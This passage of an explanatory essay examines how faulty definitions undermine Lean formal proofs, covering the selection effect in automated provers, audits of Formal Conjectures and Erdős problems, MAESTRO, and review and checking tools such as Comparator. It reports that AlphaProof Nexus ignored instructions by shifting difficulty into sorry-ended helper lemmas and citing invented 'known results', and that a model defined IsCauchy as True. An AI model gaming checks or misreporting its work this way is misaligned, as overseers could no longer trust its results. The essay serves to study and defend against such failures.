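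A larger gap is that the judge saw each declaration without the definitions it depends on. If a theorem's text contains the name `PowerBounded`, the judge has to assume that the definition matches its name, as a reader of `theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture` would. An error in a definition can therefore count against the definition's own entry but not against the theorems that use it. The audit also skips auxiliary definitions that have no counterpart in the textbook.

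### The disagreement over PowerBounded

One of the two verdicts that the researchers overturned concerned a definition. In Butcher's Definition 142A, a square matrix A is stable, or power-bounded, if there is a constant C such that ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The Lean version is:

```
def PowerBounded {A : Type*} [SeminormedRing A]
    (M : ℝ) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ k : ℕ, ‖a ^ k‖ ≤ M
```

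The language model classified the Lean definition `PowerBounded M a` as different from the textbook's because it requires a specific bound M, while the textbook only requires that some bound exist. The researchers considered the Lean definition faithful. Users can express the textbook's property as `∃ M, PowerBounded M a`, and Mathlib definitions often take such a constant as a parameter.

Both sides have a point. `PowerBounded M a` is a relation between a number and a matrix, so it isn't the textbook's property of a matrix alone. The identity matrix is power-bounded, and with the usual norm `PowerBounded 1 a` is true of it, but `PowerBounded (1/2) a` is false. Whether a theorem has the intended meaning depends on how it introduces M:

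- **In a hypothesis.** The theorem "for every M, if `PowerBounded M a`, then the method converges" is equivalent to the textbook version, because it applies as soon as any M works.
- **In a conclusion.** The theorem "for every M, `PowerBounded M a`" would require even M = 0 to be a bound, which is false for the identity matrix. The correct version needs "there exists an M".
- **For a family of matrices.** "There is an M that works for every matrix in the family" is stronger than "for every matrix in the family there is an M".

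The definition is therefore sound to build on, and the researchers' verdict is reasonable. But an auditor cannot tell from the definition alone whether the theorems that use it are right.

### Language models that write definitions

In *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested how well three language models could translate definitions, rather than theorems, for the proof assistant Isabelle. They collected 56 machine learning definitions from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers, such as the definition of a covering number. They chose machine learning because proof assistants' libraries were unlikely to contain the answers already. The table gives the share of first attempts that Isabelle accepted, excluding ten Wikipedia definitions set aside for development. The miniF2F column gives the same models' results on competition problems.

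| Model | miniF2F | Wikipedia (46) | Research papers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 3.3% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for GPT-4o correspond to only 5 of the 46 Wikipedia definitions and 4 of the 30 from papers. Its most common mistake was to use a name that was not defined in Isabelle. It did this in 50% of its attempts on the Wikipedia definitions and 57% on those from papers, compared with 24% on the competition problems. Telling the model that its code was incorrect and asking it to try again gained one more definition in each set. Supplying relevant material from Isabelle's libraries helped more, and reduced undefined-name errors by up to 43%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that definitions are harder than competition problems, which was true for GPT-4o and Llama, but DeepSeekMath had more success with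 the definitions.

These are errors that the proof assistant reports. The acceptance rates do not show how many of the accepted definitions had the right meaning. The dataset contains no reference versions to compare them with, partly because a definition can have several correct formalizations.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated this test with newer models, which write far more code that compiles. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives frontier models 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources and requires them to build missing definitions and lemmas along the way. Its main finding is that success depends more on the ability to do this than on the field of mathematics. But mathematicians wrote and checked the statements to be proved, so a model's own definitions are presumably used only in the proofs and cannot change what the theorems mean.

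Other recent work gives hints about how often definitions are wrong, but no rates. *AIProver*'s instructions to its model list three mistakes that account for most failures, one of which is formalizing the gloss (a short description that indicates which notion is meant) instead of the notion itself. This list is presumably based on experience, but the instructions contain no counts. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a language model grades translations by comparing the main statement with the source, and is told to allow auxiliary definitions if they are "reasonable". A subtle error in such a definition could pass, and even an error that was caught would only lower the grade of the whole translation.

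### What nobody has counted

No audit gives the share of faults that lie in definitions. For Formal Conjectures, someone could estimate it from the public record of changes by sorting the 291 fixes by whether they edited a definition or a theorem. Some cases would be debatable, such as the period that could be 0, but the result would be more informative than the existing categories, which sort mistakes by cause.

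The rate of wrong definitions in large projects is also unknown. Nobody has compared a random sample of Mathlib's 135,000 or so definitions with the literature, and the audit of OpenMath covered only statements that appear in the textbook. Readers could ignore the rate only if it were very low, because a theorem's meaning can depend on many definitions. Shen and colleagues found that the median result depends on 17 declarations. If one declaration in a hundred were faulty, independently of the others, such a result would have about a 16% chance of depending on a faulty one. Their largest result depends on 1,041 declarations, so even a rate of one in a thousand would make the chance about 65%.

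## Why automated provers expose and exploit faulty definitions

Automated provers succeed more often on the easy statements in a collection, and a faulty definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The error rate is therefore higher among the proved statements than in the collection as a whole.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 open problems, and faulty definitions make 3% of the formal statements weaker than intended. Suppose also that a prover solves half of the weakened statements and 1% of the faithful ones.

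- Of the 30 weakened statements, it solves 15.
- Of the 970 faithful statements, it solves about 10.

About 61% of its proofs then concern the wrong statement, although 97% of the statements in the collection were right.

More generally, let w be the share of statements that are weakened, a the prover's success rate on them, and b its success rate on faithful statements. The share of its proofs that concern a weakened statement is

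```
w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)
```

The result depends heavily on the ratio a/b. The odds that a statement is weakened are 3 to 97 in the whole collection but 150 to 97 among the solved statements, because the prover is 50 times as likely to solve a weakened statement as a faithful one.

If the prover gets better at faithful statements and nothing else changes, the share falls:

| Success rate on faithful statements | Proofs of faithful statements | Proofs of weakened statements | Share of proofs about the wrong statement |
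|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 | 61% |
| 5% | 49 | 15 | 24% |
| 10% | 97 | 15 | 13% |
| 25% | 243 | 15 | 6% |
| 50% | 485 | 15 | 3% |

The number of misleading proofs is 15 in every row. In the last row, the prover does equally well on both kinds of statement, so the share of proofs that are misleading equals the share of weakened statements in the whole collection. A better prover would probably also solve more of the weakened statements, so the share of misleading proofs would fall more slowly. For example, with success rates of 90% on weakened statements and 10% on faithful ones, the share is 22% instead of 13%. The share is highest for open problems, where provers rarely prove a faithful statement.

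A prover can exploit a faulty definition without any intent to cheat, because it searches for a proof that the kernel accepts and has no separate access to the theorem the author had in mind. With the first version of `HasPolynomialGrowth`, the one-line proof about finite groups correctly proved the difficult direction as written, and any competent search would find it long before Gromov's argument.

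### What AlphaProof finds in Formal Conjectures

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, a Lean prover that Google DeepMind trained with reinforcement learning, and other provers on their collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. According to *Formal Conjectures*, manual inspection of the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". The calculation above predicts this for a prover that can solve very few open problems. But the remark is weak evidence of the effect's size because it gives no count, covers disproofs as well as proofs, and doesn't separate faulty definitions from other mistakes.

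Erdős problem 918 is an example. It concerns the chromatic number of a graph, which is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. In one of Erdős's papers, the problem is to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀, where ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. Another of his papers requires the subgraphs to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. An internal Lean draft used this second version, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution to it, even for induced subgraphs.

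A short argument shows why "exactly ℵ₀" is impossible:

1. Take any ℵ₁ vertices of such a graph. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for them.
2. Since ℵ₁ is larger than ℵ₀, some colour must occur on ℵ₁ of these vertices.
3. No edge joins two vertices of that colour, so they form an induced subgraph with chromatic number 1, which is not ℵ₀.

The solution does not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. It helped reveal that his two papers were inconsistent, and the maintainers replaced "exactly" with "at most".

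Results on the project's two frozen test sets depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems. AlphaProof, its successor AlphaProof Nexus and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no proofs for the 100 open problems in initial runs with modest budgets. On the 100 statements that are not open, AlphaProof proved between 43% and 49%, depending on how long it searched. Three of those 100 were weaker than intended, so they account for at most about 7% of its proofs.

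The score of zero on the open problems also suggests that few of them had an easy shortcut, since a shortcut would have led to a proof. Earlier runs may be part of the reason, because the maintainers correct the faults that provers expose and run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. These checks should remove the most easily exploited faults first, so the selection effect is probably weaker in a collection that provers have already searched than in a new one.

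### Apparent solutions to Erdős and OEIS problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in Formal Conjectures in early February 2026. In this system, a language model writes and revises proof attempts, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. The system solved 9 of the problems. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

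The paper doesn't report how many other proofs failed that check, or how many of the failures were due to definitions. If 3% of the 353 statements had been weakened and the system had solved half of those, it would have produced about 5 misleading proofs alongside the 9 genuine ones. The 3% and the half are again invented, but even a low rate of faults could have affected a large part of the results.

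The paper describes two cases in which the meaning of one word was at fault. Erdős problem 125 is about the sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the set of these sums has positive density. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof that took "density" to mean natural density (the limiting proportion). The question was then amended to refer to lower density, and the system proved that the lower density is 0.

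The second result is stronger, because a lower density of 0 rules out a positive natural density. But someone can also answer "no" to the natural-density version by showing that the proportion has no limit, which would leave the lower density undecided. Even the stronger result leaves open whether the upper density is positive, as people pointed out on the Erdős problems website. The first part of problem 741 was similarly corrected, from natural to upper density.

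A third case concerns whether functions take real or complex values. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two spaces of functions on a commutative group are the same. The system solved a version for real-valued functions, and Green then said he had meant complex-valued ones. The team numerically found a candidate counterexample on a group with three elements, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it settles the intended problem. A proof of the wrong version can therefore be useful if someone who knows the intended version sees it soon enough.

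Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the system on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The language model Gemini selected 500 conjectures, and an agent based on Gemini translated them into Lean. Eight no longer worked in a newer version of Lean and were removed, leaving 492. Before attempting a conjecture, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove test lemmas stating that the formal definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence. The paper reports 44 proofs that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and new, but again doesn't give the number of rejected proofs.

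The test lemmas check only part of each statement. One of the 44 conjectures is about a sequence of determinants that begins 1, 48, 161856. These are the coefficients of a power series A(x), and the conjecture is that the eighth root of A(x/3) has integer coefficients. A test lemma can confirm the first three determinants, but it would not detect a mistake in the definition of the eighth root.

### An audit by disproof

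A prover can also search for faults by trying to disprove statements that ought to be true. MAESTRO, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, does this as a side effect of trying to prove them. Each task gives the system imports, definitions and hypotheses that it may not change, and a target theorem that ends in `sorry`. Several AI workers try to prove the target or lemmas that might imply it. A worker that fails must report what it tried and why it failed, and if it suspects a statement is false, it must supply a counterexample checked in Lean.

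A coordinating model reads all these reports. If a lemma is false, the model changes the plan, since the system came up with the lemma itself. If the evidence suggests that the target is false, the model can try to disprove it. A run can therefore end with a proof or a disproof, and Lean checks either one.

Li and colleagues tested MAESTRO with four language models on seven mathematics benchmarks and three software benchmarks. The system disproved 22 targets, of which at least eight came from the software benchmark NTP4VC, three from FATE-X, two from PutnamBench and one from arXivLean. Five of the 22 stem from the same mistake, the faulty array swap. NTP4VC and PutnamBench alone contain 1,272 statements, so the system disproved less than 2% of all the targets.

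If a prover disproves the formal version of a theorem that mathematicians have already proved, the formal statement is almost certainly faulty. A disproof is weaker evidence of a faulty statement for software, where the program itself may be wrong, and for open problems, where the conjecture may be false. In those cases, someone has to check whether the counterexample also refutes the intended claim.

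Disproof cannot find a definition that makes a true theorem too easy. The weaker statement is still true, so no disproof exists. Given the covering-system file without the condition 1 < d, MAESTRO would simply return the class 0 mod 1 as a proof, and the benchmark would record a success. The table shows what happens to a theorem whose intended version is true:

| Effect of the faulty definition | Example | What a perfect prover returns |
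|---|---|---|
| The statement becomes false | Gromov's equivalence with growth bounded at n = 0 | A disproof |
| The statement becomes stronger but stays true | Hough's theorem with modulus 1 allowed | A proof that also covers the intended theorem |
| The statement becomes weaker | The difficult half of Gromov's theorem with growth bounded at n = 0 | A proof that may say nothing about the intended theorem |

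A theorem that is vacuous because its hypotheses contradict each other is a partial exception, since a prover can expose the fault by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. But someone has to request this derivation as a separate task, because a prover working on the theorem itself would report an ordinary success.

Real provers also fail to disprove many false statements. The audit of 100 statements in Formal Conjectures found 4 that could not be proved as stated, but AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 in ten runs at each of two search budgets. The 22 disproofs are therefore a lower bound on the number of false statements, and they don't indicate how many statements are too weak.

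As provers improve, unprovable statements make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are unprovable. A prover that solves 20% of the rest fails on 802 statements, of which about 1% are unprovable. A prover that solves 99% of the rest fails on about 20, and half of those are unprovable. Provers may already have reached this stage on PutnamBench. MAESTRO solved 669 of the benchmark's 672 problems and disproved two statements. If all 669 solutions were proofs of the original statements, those two are among the three problems it did not solve. Checking a strong prover's failures is thus an efficient way to find false statements, but it misses weakened statements that the prover has proved.

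### When one system writes the definitions and the proof

When other people write the statement, a prover can benefit only from faults already in it, but a system that writes both the definitions and the proof can also introduce new ones. When a proof fails, the system may look for a better argument or change the definition, and Lean accepts the result in both cases.

The invented figures from the start of this section show how much difference this could make. Suppose the system writes a new version of the statement after every failed attempt. Each version has a 3% chance of being weakened, and the prover again succeeds on half of the weakened versions and 1% of the faithful ones. Each attempt then has about a 2.5% chance of producing an accepted proof. After up to 100 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems, about 92% have an accepted proof. As before, 61% of these proofs are about the wrong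 statement, but that is now about 560 theorems instead of 15.

Even this is optimistic, because it gives each faithful version an independent 1% chance of being proved. A second faithful version of a hard theorem is usually about as hard as the first, so most of the additional proofs would come from weakened versions.

Systems differ in how much they may write themselves:

- **Definitions used only in the proof.** AlphaProof Nexus may add definitions and lemmas in marked parts of the file, and a separate check confirms that the target theorem has not changed.
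- **A value in the statement.** Some problems leave a blank for the answer. For an optimization algorithm, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the system choose the schedule of step sizes as well as prove how fast the algorithm converges, and it found a schedule with a better guarantee than the known one. Such an answer needs a human reader. If the question is "what is the smallest n with property P?", the answer "the smallest n with property P" is correct but useless, and Lean may well accept it.
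- **The program.** In MAESTRO's programming tasks, the specification is fixed and the system writes the code. A second model rejects code that passes its tests but does not use the requested algorithm or is too slow. This is necessary because a simpler program might satisfy the specification too.
- **Everything.** A system that formalizes a textbook or its own research may write the definitions, the theorem and the proof. Nothing in Lean then ties the result to the intended notion.

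Fixing the statement in advance prevents a prover from changing it to fit a proof. The selection effect remains, however, because provers are more likely to prove statements that already contained mistakes when they were in the collection.

### How often provers choose convenient definitions

None of these studies measures how often a system picks a definition because it makes the proof easier. The closest observation comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who examined the best unfinished attempts on a random sample of problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve. Despite explicit instructions not to, the system frequently moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma, which restated the target in a slightly different form and ended in `sorry`. In several other attempts, it relied on invented lemmas that it described as known results from the literature.

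Lean catches both habits, because a proof that contains `sorry` does not count. But it does not detect when a definition removes the difficulty instead. A system with this tendency would probably write such definitions sometimes if it were allowed to, and the line that defined `IsCauchy` as `True` shows that language models can produce them. Neither observation shows how often this happens.

In an audit of OpenMath, the numerical analysis textbook that an AI system formalized, a language model judged that 42% of the formal statements differed from the book's. A mistake that made a theorem false would have prevented a complete proof, so most mistakes in finished proofs should be of other kinds, such as weakened claims. The audit compared only the final text with the book, so it cannot show whether the system changed a definition after a proof failed or misread the book at the start.

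MAESTRO records each change to its plan and the evidence that led to it, but its target definitions are frozen, so the record cannot include changes to them. A similar record from a system that writes its own definitions would show how often a definition changed after a failed proof, and whether the new version was weaker.

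## How definitions are reviewed and tested

Settling the definitions before a prover starts work helps only if they are right. People check definitions by reading them, by proving test lemmas (short statements that a definition behaves as expected), and by proving that they agree with definitions others already trust. A definition that fails any correct check is wrong, but how much a passed check shows depends on the method.

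The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows each one applied to the first version of `HasPolynomialGrowth`. That version required the growth function to be at most C·nᵈ even at n = 0, so it was true of exactly the finite groups.

| Method | Test | Result for the faulty definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Compare with Gromov's paper, which has r ≥ 1 | Depends on the reader |
| Example | The integers have polynomial growth | Fails |
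| Non-example | A free group on two generators does not | Passes |
| Boundary case | The group with one element has polynomial growth | Passes |
| Boundary case | The bound makes sense at n = 0 | Fails |
| Basic property | Finitely generated subgroups inherit polynomial growth | Passes |
| Basic property | Every finitely generated commutative group has it | Fails |
| Characterization | It is equivalent to being virtually nilpotent | Fails |
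| Equivalence theorem | It agrees with Gromov's own wording | Fails |

### Reading the definition

Every other method also depends on reading, because someone has to read the tests. The value of a reader's approval depends on what the reader knows. The mistake in `HasPolynomialGrowth` was in `∀ n : ℕ`. A group theorist might not know that Lean's ℕ includes 0, and a Lean expert who does might not work out what the bound requires at n = 0. Even a reader who noticed the difference from Gromov's r ≥ 1 would have to decide whether it matters, since including 0 is harmless with a bound such as C·(n + 1)ᵈ.

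### Examples, non-examples and boundary cases

Two test lemmas for polynomial growth could look like this, with the proofs left out:

```
example : HasPolynomialGrowth (Multiplicative ℤ)
example : ¬ HasPolynomialGrowth (FreeGroup (Fin 2))
```

The definition applies only to groups written multiplicatively, so the group of integers appears as `Multiplicative ℤ`, with its addition written as multiplication. The free group on a and b consists of all words in a, b and their inverses in which no letter stands next to its inverse. There are four choices for the first letter and three for each later one, so 2·3ⁿ − 1 elements have length at most n. This number eventually exceeds C·nᵈ for any C and d.

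The first version of the definition excludes every infinite group, so nobody could have proved the lemma about the integers under it. The lemma about the free group is true under both versions, so an author who tested only that lemma would have been wrongly reassured. The author might still have noticed the problem from the proof, which would not need to count words because the same short argument works for every infinite group. A test lemma that is much easier to prove than it should be is a reason to check the definition again.

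A definition needs to be tested on at least one example, which can show that it is too narrow, and at least one non-example, which can show that it is too wide. The example also has to be typical. A wrong definition of polynomial growth can pass a test on a finite group, but the property is only interesting for infinite groups.

Boundary cases are examples from the extremes. For a property of groups, the obvious choice is the group with one element, but it satisfies the first version with C = 1 and d = 0, so it does not reveal the mistake. The mistake is at n = 0, the smallest value of a variable inside the definition. The lemma `GrowthFunction S 0 = 1` is true, but comparing it with the bound at n = 0 shows that the two conflict when d is at least 1. It therefore helps to work out what the formula requires at the smallest value of every variable in a definition.

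### Basic properties

A general property can be a weaker test of a definition than one good example, even though the property covers infinitely many objects. Polynomial growth passes from a group to its finitely generated subgroups and its quotients, and from two groups to their product. Finiteness does too, so the faulty definition has all three properties. Even a definition that nothing satisfies would have them, because each property only requires that if some groups satisfy the definition, others do too. A better test is a theorem that connects the definition to a separate concept, such as the theorem that every finitely generated commutative group has polynomial growth.

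People can also test a definition by using it to prove the intended theorem. *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, on the Lean package website Reservoir, encourages people to check the statements of olympiad problems by formalizing their solutions. A complete proof rules out a false statement, but it rules out one that is too weak only if someone compares the formal proof with the solution on paper and finds that it carries out the same steps.

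### Characterizations and equivalence theorems

A characterization is a set of properties that only the intended notion has. Gromov's theorem characterizes polynomial growth for finitely generated groups, since it states that such a group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent. Proving both directions in Lean would show that the definition of polynomial growth is right for these groups, as long as the definition of "virtually nilpotent" is right. Trying to prove the easier direction, from virtually nilpotent to polynomial growth, is enough to expose a definition that is too narrow. Only the harder direction could expose one that is too wide, so a complete check would require proving Gromov's main theorem.

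Proving an equivalence theorem often takes less work. Suppose a second author has formalized Gromov's wording with real radii r ≥ 1, and others trust that version. To prove that it implies the first version of `HasPolynomialGrowth`, the first author would have to take a group with a bound such as 3n and find a bound of the same form that also holds at n = 0. The proof cannot succeed, because the integers have no such bound. A completed equivalence theorem shows that the two definitions agree on every object it covers, and it lets users transfer theorems from one definition to the other.

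Proving two definitions equivalent does not test what they share. If both used the same `GrowthFunction`, and that function mistakenly always returned 0, every finitely generated group would satisfy both definitions and the equivalence theorem would still hold. The shared function needs its own tests, such as a lemma that it gives 2n + 1 for the integers with generating set S = {1}.

### The example files of the Liquid Tensor Experiment

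Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, and they did so in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The theorem is that, for certain spaces of measures and certain vector spaces, all the Ext groups in degree 1 and above are zero. Ext groups describe, roughly, how two algebraic objects can be combined into a larger one.

According to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, the team joked after finishing that it might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero everywhere, which would have made the main theorem trivial. To convince themselves and others that this had not happened, the team wrote a folder of example files for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. Readers are meant to look through the examples, then read the short final statement.

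The file on the real numbers contains a characterization in three parts:

1. The real numbers are an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and likewise for lower bounds.
2. Any other ordered field with this property is isomorphic to them.
3. There is only one such isomorphism.

The uniqueness parts would be worth little without the first, since they would not show that Lean's real numbers have the property.

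To test their definition of Ext, the team proved a standard first exercise, that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n for every n except 0. The exception arises because Mathlib's ℤ/0 is ℤ, and Ext¹(ℤ, ℤ) is zero. Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ/2) has two elements, so Ext as they defined it is not always zero. The exercise tests the same definition that the main theorem uses, because the team defined Ext once for a large class of categories. That class includes both ordinary abelian groups, which the exercise is about, and condensed abelian groups, which the theorem is about and which also carry topological information.

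The team also checked its definition of Ext by proving a property that determines Ext up to isomorphism. The Ext groups form a δ-functor, a sequence of constructions in degrees 0, 1, 2 and so on, with maps that connect each degree to the next. In degree 0, Ext is the group of maps between the two objects. The team proved that any natural map from this group to degree 0 of another δ-functor extends to all higher degrees in exactly one way. But Mathlib had no definition of a δ-functor at the time, so this check, unlike the exercise with ℤ/n, depends on another of the project's own definitions.

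Other files contain a proof that the project's space of measures is isomorphic to one built from the usual definition of a measure, and an "if and only if" theorem for when something is a condensed abelian group. According to the Lean community's post, the project also differs from its source in one respect. Clausen and Scholze limit the size of the sets they use, whereas the Lean version follows a closely related approach by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine.

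The team wrote these files after completing the proof, so a failed check could have invalidated much of the work. Writing the tests together with the definitions would usually take less effort. Reaching the definitions took a long time in itself. Buzzard (2025) recalled that under ten lines of Scholze's text reduced the theorem to a concrete statement with an eight-page proof. The community formalized that statement and its proof in six months, but the remaining lines took more than a year.

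### Review in Mathlib

Everything that enters Mathlib passes through human review. The Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* describes two stages. Experienced contributors first comment on a proposal until they consider it ready, and a maintainer then makes the final decision. According to the community's *Mathlib's values*, checking that definitions are correct is "perhaps the most important function of review", because Lean cannot check whether a definition matches what its author intended.

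The guidelines ask several things of a new definition:

- **A description.** Every definition needs a comment that explains it in words. A program checks that the comment exists, and the Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* asks reviewers to check that it is accurate.
- **A source.** If the notion comes from the literature, reviewers should encourage the author to cite it. The guide calls a connection to the literature an extra sanity check that the material is relevant.
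- **Lemmas.** A definition should come with lemmas that use it. Ideally these characterize it completely, but a partial characterization is still very desirable.
- **A suitable form.** Reviewers should ask whether this is the best way to formalize the concept, a question that the guide marks as very difficult.

Lemmas that characterize a definition are one of the strongest tests in the table, but most definitions will probably get only a partial characterization. Lemmas that only use a definition as a hypothesis would not have exposed the extra axiom in Mathlib's ordered monoids.

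Mathlib also tends to use general definitions, so its manifolds may be infinite-dimensional and its calculus covers the p-adic numbers. This makes the library more useful, but it can leave reviewers without a textbook definition to compare against. The definition of a model with corners, for example, was once too general because it allowed fractal edges.

Mathlib has few reviewers for its size. In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, including 26 maintainers, when the library had about 116,000 definitions. That is roughly 2,200 definitions per reviewer, although many of the definitions were generated automatically. The Lean community describes review capacity as constantly saturated and says that many reviewers will not review a contribution unless a human wrote it. A project whose definitions come from an AI system therefore cannot count on Mathlib's reviewers to check them.

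### Review and tests in Formal Conjectures

Formal Conjectures has to rely more on tests, because most of its research statements have no formal proof that could reveal a mistake. *Formal Conjectures* reports that experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Mathlib maintainers and other specialists also audited the general setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025.

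Google DeepMind's contributors' guide, *Ways to contribute*, allows contributors to write their own definitions but asks them to add basic tests. The collection now has 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements, which develop the basic theory of a definition so that others can reuse it. Together they make up 36.4% of the collection, and all but 45 have a recorded proof. Those 45 end in `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so they don't yet establish anything.

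The tests are unevenly spread. Statements from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences include about four supporting statements (tests, API statements and textbook results) for every research statement, while the Erdős problems have about one supporting statement for every four research statements. This is partly reasonable, since many Erdős problems need only Mathlib's definitions, while a sequence often needs its own and is easy to test on its first few terms. But the total number of tests is a poor guide to how well tested any particular definition is.

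Authors are also encouraged to state solved special cases next to an open conjecture, because a disproof of a solved case would point to a faulty definition. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of entries 1 and −1 whose rows are perpendicular, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. Mathematicians have proved this for all k up to 166, so the file can contain those cases as well as the first open one, k = 167.

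Before merging a contribution, the maintainers run AlphaProof on it, and reviewers use language models to compare the formal text with its source. Corrections go only into the next numbered version, so the 14 unfaithful statements in the frozen set of 100 remain there. Anyone who cites a score on that set should therefore say which version they used. For newer frozen sets, the maintainers selected problems partly by how confident they were in the formalization.

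### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

A definition that has passed review is useful only if the final proof is about that definition. Comparator and SafeVerify check this automatically. Comparator works with two files. The challenge file contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution file contains the submitted proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the program does the following:

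1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a malicious file should not be able to affect the rest of the computer.
2. It compares every declaration that the challenge theorem's statement uses with the declaration of the same name in the solution.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel again.

Comparator would reject a submission that changed `HasPolynomialGrowth` or a definition several levels below it. But if the challenge file contained the faulty version, Comparator would accept the one-line proof about finite groups as a proof of Gromov's main theorem. The challenge file, everything it imports and any precompiled copy of Mathlib therefore have to be trustworthy from the start. The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator the gold standard for checking proofs and lists human error in the challenge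 file among the remaining risks.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a similar tool that compares two compiled files. For every declaration in the target file, the submission must contain one with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, except where the target's definition depends on `sorry`. This exception lets solvers fill in missing values, but it can also let them change definitions that were meant to stay fixed. Suppose a target file sets a number `bound` to `sorry` and defines `IsGood n` as "n is a prime greater than `bound`". Since `IsGood` depends on `bound`, a submission may replace the body of `IsGood` with something else, such as `True`. The documentation suggests passing the missing value to the other definition as an argument, so that the definition no longer depends on `sorry`.

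Open values can also cause trouble in Comparator. Its documentation gives this example, in which the solver is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge :
    RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

A solver could define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem would then be trivial, and Comparator would accept it. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever a solver fills in a definition. Formal Conjectures now avoids this problem for yes-or-no questions by stating the claim directly and letting solvers prove either it or its negation.

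Rute (2025) pointed out that both tools need a challenge file. For a new theorem, someone first has to write this file, and its definitions need the same review as any others.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

The formal proofs behind the 2026 announcements on the Jacobian conjecture, the Hopf problem and the Navier–Stokes equations used statements already in Formal Conjectures. Using existing statements keeps authors from fitting the definitions to their proofs, and it can save time. By OpenAI's account, its work on Navier–Stokes began on September 1, 2026, and the Lean verification was complete on September 6. Outside experts could hardly have reviewed a new set of definitions in those five days.

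The three results depend on their definitions to different degrees. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit polynomial map, which a reader can check without Lean by calculating a determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. No short calculation can do this for the Hopf problem, so a reader has to trust a formal definition of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

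The Navier–Stokes statement follows Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem. The equations are

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν Δu − ∇p + f,    ∇ · u = 0
```

where u is the fluid's velocity, p the pressure, ν > 0 the viscosity and f an external force. The official description offers four alternatives to prove. In alternatives (C) and (D), the claim is that for some smooth starting velocity and force there is no smooth solution for all time. (C) is about ordinary space and (D) about a periodic version. OpenAI's theorem gives a smooth force under which a fluid that starts at rest reaches unbounded velocity by time 1, while its energy stays bounded.

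The force is essential to this result, since a fluid at rest would otherwise stay at rest. According to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force because they assumed it made no difference to whether solutions break down. The formal statement can therefore match the official text and still differ from the problem many mathematicians had in mind, which is whether solutions can break down with no force. OpenAI's theorem does not answer that question. But Quanta Magazine quotes Fefferman as being "thrilled that the problem was solved". This disagreement is about which problem matters, so checking the Lean definitions against the official text could not resolve it.

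A mistake in a definition can strengthen one alternative and weaken another. Suppose a formal version expressed kinetic energy with Mathlib's integral, which has the value 0 for functions that are not integrable. Flows with infinite energy would then count as having bounded energy. Alternative (C), which claims that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists, would become stronger, so a proof of it would still settle the official question. Alternative (A), which claims that such solutions always exist when there is no force, would become weaker, so a proof of it might not settle anything.

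Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, fixed all the statements in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledged that its staff were not Lean experts and were looking for additional expert reviewers, and that the 18 statements formalized by AI might contain errors. Thomas Bloom reviewed all 18.

The benchmark accepts either a proof or a disproof, so a faulty definition can raise a score whether it makes a statement true or false. On an ordinary benchmark, a definition that makes a statement false would lower scores. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one of them by disproof, and four other models solved none. A single faulty statement could therefore have accounted for half of the best score. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved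 17 of the problems. Mathematicians can also use each solution to check the formal statement, by comparing the argument with the question Erdős asked.

### When the tester shares the misunderstanding

Authors who misunderstand a notion will probably repeat the mistake in their tests. Someone who believes that 1 is prime may add a test lemma that 1 is prime, prove it, and conclude that the definition works.

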